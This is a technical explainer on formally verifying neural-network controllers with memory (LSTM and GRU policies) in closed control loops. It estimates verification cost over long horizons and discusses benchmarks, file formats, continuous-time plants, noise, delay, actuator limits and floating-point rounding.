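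An ONNX model keeps no state between calls, so the surrounding program has to pass the updated hidden and cell states, h′ and c′, back in at the next step. A model that takes one step per call suits a control loop better than one that takes a whole sequence, because the next observation depends on the action.

VNN-LIB, the format for the property to be proved, was a greater obstacle until recently. Version 1.0 could not express properties that involve several networks or several uses of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows both, along with nonlinear arithmetic. An engineer could therefore declare one copy of the policy per time step and constrain each copy's hidden-state input to equal the previous copy's hidden-state output. This would unroll the network in the property file, so a 500-step problem would need 500 copies.

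Tools do not yet support all of the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that developers handled most version 2.0 benchmarks but fell back on version 1.0 files when they met unfamiliar constructs. PyRAT, whose listed network types include recurrent networks, added support for multiple networks and inputs for the 2026 competition.

To check a proposed inductive invariant, the engineer puts the plant's equations and the policy into one ONNX network that computes a single step of the joint state. This doesn't require several copies or the new format. If the invariant is a box, the property is that every input in the box gives an output in the box. Version 1.0 can express this property, and any open-loop tool that supports the network's operations can try to prove it.

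No standard file format describes a whole control loop. ARCH-COMP distributes its plant models as program code and its properties as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a common format that would also specify the control period and how the controller connects to the plant. For recurrent policies, such a format would also need the initial hidden state and when the controller resets it.

### The size of a ten-second loop

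Suppose a policy with one LSTM layer of 256 units runs 50 times a second for 10 seconds, which makes 500 steps. At each step, every LSTM unit computes three sigmoids, two tanh functions and three products. The total is

- 500 × 256 × 5 = 640,000 activations;
- 500 × 256 × 3 = 384,000 gate products.

The Lunar Lander policy that Hosseini and colleagues verified had two layers of 32 ReLUs, which makes 640 activations over the 10 steps they checked. The hypothetical loop has a thousand times as many, but verifying it would not simply take a thousand times as long.

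Interval arithmetic, the fastest method, might take less than a second, but its bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful. Most of the work is multiplying the hidden state by four 256 × 256 weight matrices, which takes about 131 million multiplications over 500 steps. That is about 4,300 times as many as for the Lunar Lander policy, but still a small number for an ordinary processor.

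Methods that give tighter bounds scale worse. Backward bound propagation can trace every step back to the start, so a 500-step horizon requires passing through 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 steps, compared with 55 for a 10-step horizon. That is about 2,300 times as many, and the wider layer and the gate products add further work.

The number of activations is even less informative for exact methods. On Lunar Lander, the solving time grew by a factor of at least 1.5 per step. If that rate continued, another 490 steps would multiply the solving time by about 10⁸⁶. This extrapolates from a few steps on one small problem, but it rules out waiting for faster computers. An exact MILP also could not represent the LSTM's curved functions.

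Verification time can also differ greatly between networks of the same size. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle using either a conventionally trained controller or one trained on sets of states to make it more robust. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the conventional controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one, a 180-fold difference. The difference was about sixfold for CROWN-Reach.

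An ARCH-COMP benchmark with a memoryless controller gives a better idea of how hard it is to verify 500 steps. The controller balances a pole on a cart and must keep the pole almost motionless between the eighth and tenth seconds. It has a latency of 0.02 seconds. If that is also its control period, the run has 500 steps, as many as the hypothetical LSTM loop. CORA verified the benchmark in 227 seconds, but only after its developers shrank the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues report that the benchmark is hard for most tools and suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser.

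### What would reduce the work

A one-second horizon would cut the hypothetical LSTM problem to 64,000 activations and 38,400 products. To cover all 10 seconds, a verifier could analyse ten such segments in turn, starting each later segment from a set that contains every joint state reachable at the end of the previous one. But the LSTM's memory consists of 512 numbers, and if the verifier stores only a range for each, it loses the relations between them at each of the nine boundaries between segments.

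An inductive invariant would reduce the problem to one step, with 1,280 activations and 768 products, and the proof would hold for runs of any length. But it is hard to find an invariant over the plant's state and all 512 memory values. Because the invariant must cover every step of the run, it is usually larger than the reachable set at any one step, which loosens the bounds on each gate.

Coarser bounds save time without changing the horizon. In Zhang and Xu's method, the user gets them by allowing fewer binary variables. For an LSTM, the user would split the inputs of its curved functions and products less finely. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier could split only a tiny fraction of the 640,000 activations.

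The engineer can also choose a smaller policy. The GRU that Eschmann and colleagues flew on ten quadrotors has 16 units and runs 100 times a second. Over 10 seconds, its recurrent layer computes 48,000 activations and 48,000 products. That is still far more than any closed-loop proof for a recurrent policy has covered, but only about a thirteenth of the activations in the hypothetical loop. Robust training might reduce the time further. It helped a lot on the obstacle benchmark, but that benchmark's controllers have no memory.

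### Nonlinear plants in continuous time

A real plant keeps moving while the controller holds its last action. Vern and the code by Zhang and Xu both use discrete-time models, so their proofs do not cover the moments between control steps. For example, a drone could dip below its minimum height and recover before the next step, and the property would still hold in the model.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also enclose the continuous motion. Running time depends heavily on the plant and the tool. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a policy with three layers of 64 units, must reach and hold a target height within 50 control steps. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

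Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simply connecting a plant tool to a network tool leads to severe over-approximation. CROWN-Reach avoids some of this by combining the policy's linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models, which keeps the relation between state and action. A recurrent version would also need to keep their relation to the hidden state.

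A tool that divides the starting set into parts does not necessarily need many times more parts when the controller has memory. A controller that has just been switched on has one known hidden state, so dividing the plant's starting states also narrows the range of later hidden states. If the controller is already running, the tool may also have to divide the range of possible hidden states.

### Noise and delay

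Verifiers usually treat noise as an unknown number within fixed limits. Hosseini and colleagues' recursive MILP can include such a number at every step, and set-based methods can add it to the reachable set. With three noisy sensors, the 500-step loop gains 1,500 variables. The noise also loosens the bounds, which is usually the bigger problem, because they must cover the policy's response to every possible combination of errors.

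ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, includes a small disturbance in the acceleration. JuliaReach's proof assumes this disturbance is an unknown constant, so it does not cover one that varies during a run. This assumption would be riskier with a recurrent policy, because a changing error could build up in the hidden state.

A fixed delay is easier to include. If actions take two control steps to reach the motors, the verifier adds a shift register that holds the last two actions. For a drone with four motors, this adds eight numbers to the joint state. As with an observation window, the extra numbers slow a MILP only a little but greatly slow methods that divide the state space into boxes.

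Irregular timing is harder to verify. If any camera frame may fail to arrive, 10 steps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of missing frames. A MILP can encode them with one binary variable per step. The engineer also has to specify what the software does when a frame is missing, because a recurrent policy that reprocesses the old frame will end up with a different hidden state from one that skips the update.

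Timing assumptions can reverse a verification result even when the controller has no memory. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it meets its specification. The tool immrax instead models the controller as reacting continuously, and the same controller then fails because the pendulum has not reached the required range after half a second.

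### Action limits

Real motors have a maximum force. If a policy requests an action u but the motor can deliver only values between −a and a, the plant receives

−a + ReLU(u + a) − ReLU(u − a).

Any method that handles ReLUs can therefore handle the motor limit exactly. The limit adds at most two unstable ReLUs per motor at each step, or 1,000 per motor over 500 steps, and bound propagation removes those that cannot affect the result. The limit has a greater effect on a stability proof, because if the plant is linear and unstable, the proof can cover only a region around the target.

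Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead. In Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' 2019 cart-and-pole benchmark, the network has two outputs, and the larger one determines whether to push left or right with a force of 10. If the reachable set includes states with different decisions, the verifier has to split the set by decision or allow both actions for every state in it. Splitting can double the number of sets at every step, while allowing both actions loosens the bounds. A recurrent policy makes such splits more likely because its decision can differ between runs with the same plant state.

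### Floating-point arithmetic

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed controller rounds the result of every operation. The order of operations also affects rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two processors.

VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 to deal with such differences. The organisers now run every reported counterexample through one fixed version of the ONNX software. The input must meet the specification exactly. If the output meets it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle what the network would do in exact arithmetic.

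Rounding errors that are negligible in a single step can grow large enough to matter in an unstable control loop. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.0000001, which is typical of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1. The total after 500 steps is about 0.1 if the loop amplifies existing errors by 2% per step, but it never exceeds 0.000005 if the loop shrinks them by 2% per step. A recurrent policy's memory is another way for errors to carry over from one step to the next.

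A verifier can account for rounding by adding a small unknown error to every result the deployed software computes. PyRAT's developers state that its analysis accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, though this may not cover a controller that performs the operations in a different order. Using an inductive invariant is simpler, because the kind of margin that absorbs errors in the plant model can also absorb the rounding error from one step.

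### Low demand or a hard problem

Tools may lack support for recurrent networks because few people have asked for it. ARCH-COMP's neural category builds on a 2019 collection that contained only feedforward controllers, and the category still has no others. VNN-COMP accepts proposals from outside, but none of its 25 benchmarks with known network types includes a recurrent network. Tool developers did not vote such networks down, since every benchmark in 2026 received enough votes to count.

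Shared benchmarks seem to encourage progress. In 2019, NNV took 305 seconds to verify a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. It took 27 seconds on the corresponding benchmark in 2025, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than 4 seconds in 2026. Faster computers account for some of the difference, but developers could also improve their tools by working on a common problem.

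Programming effort is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. Two people at Stony Brook University used the AI programming tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it finished second in VNN-COMP 2026. Adding a hidden state to an existing closed-loop tool should be a smaller job.

Existing methods slow down quickly, and demand cannot explain why. The tool that Hosseini and colleagues built specifically for recurrent controllers took several minutes to verify 10 steps of a 64-unit policy. Verifying 500 steps of a memoryless controller is still difficult even for tools with years of development, and a recurrent policy makes this harder.

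Low demand could therefore plausibly explain why no major tool accepts a small recurrent controller in closed loop, but not why nobody has verified a large one for 10 seconds. A modest benchmark could test whether low demand explains the lack of tool support. For example, a 16-unit GRU could balance ARCH-COMP's pendulum for 20 steps using only the pendulum's angle. Its recurrent layer would compute 960 activations and 960 products. The number of activations is close to the 640 that Hosseini and colleagues have already handled in a plain RNN.
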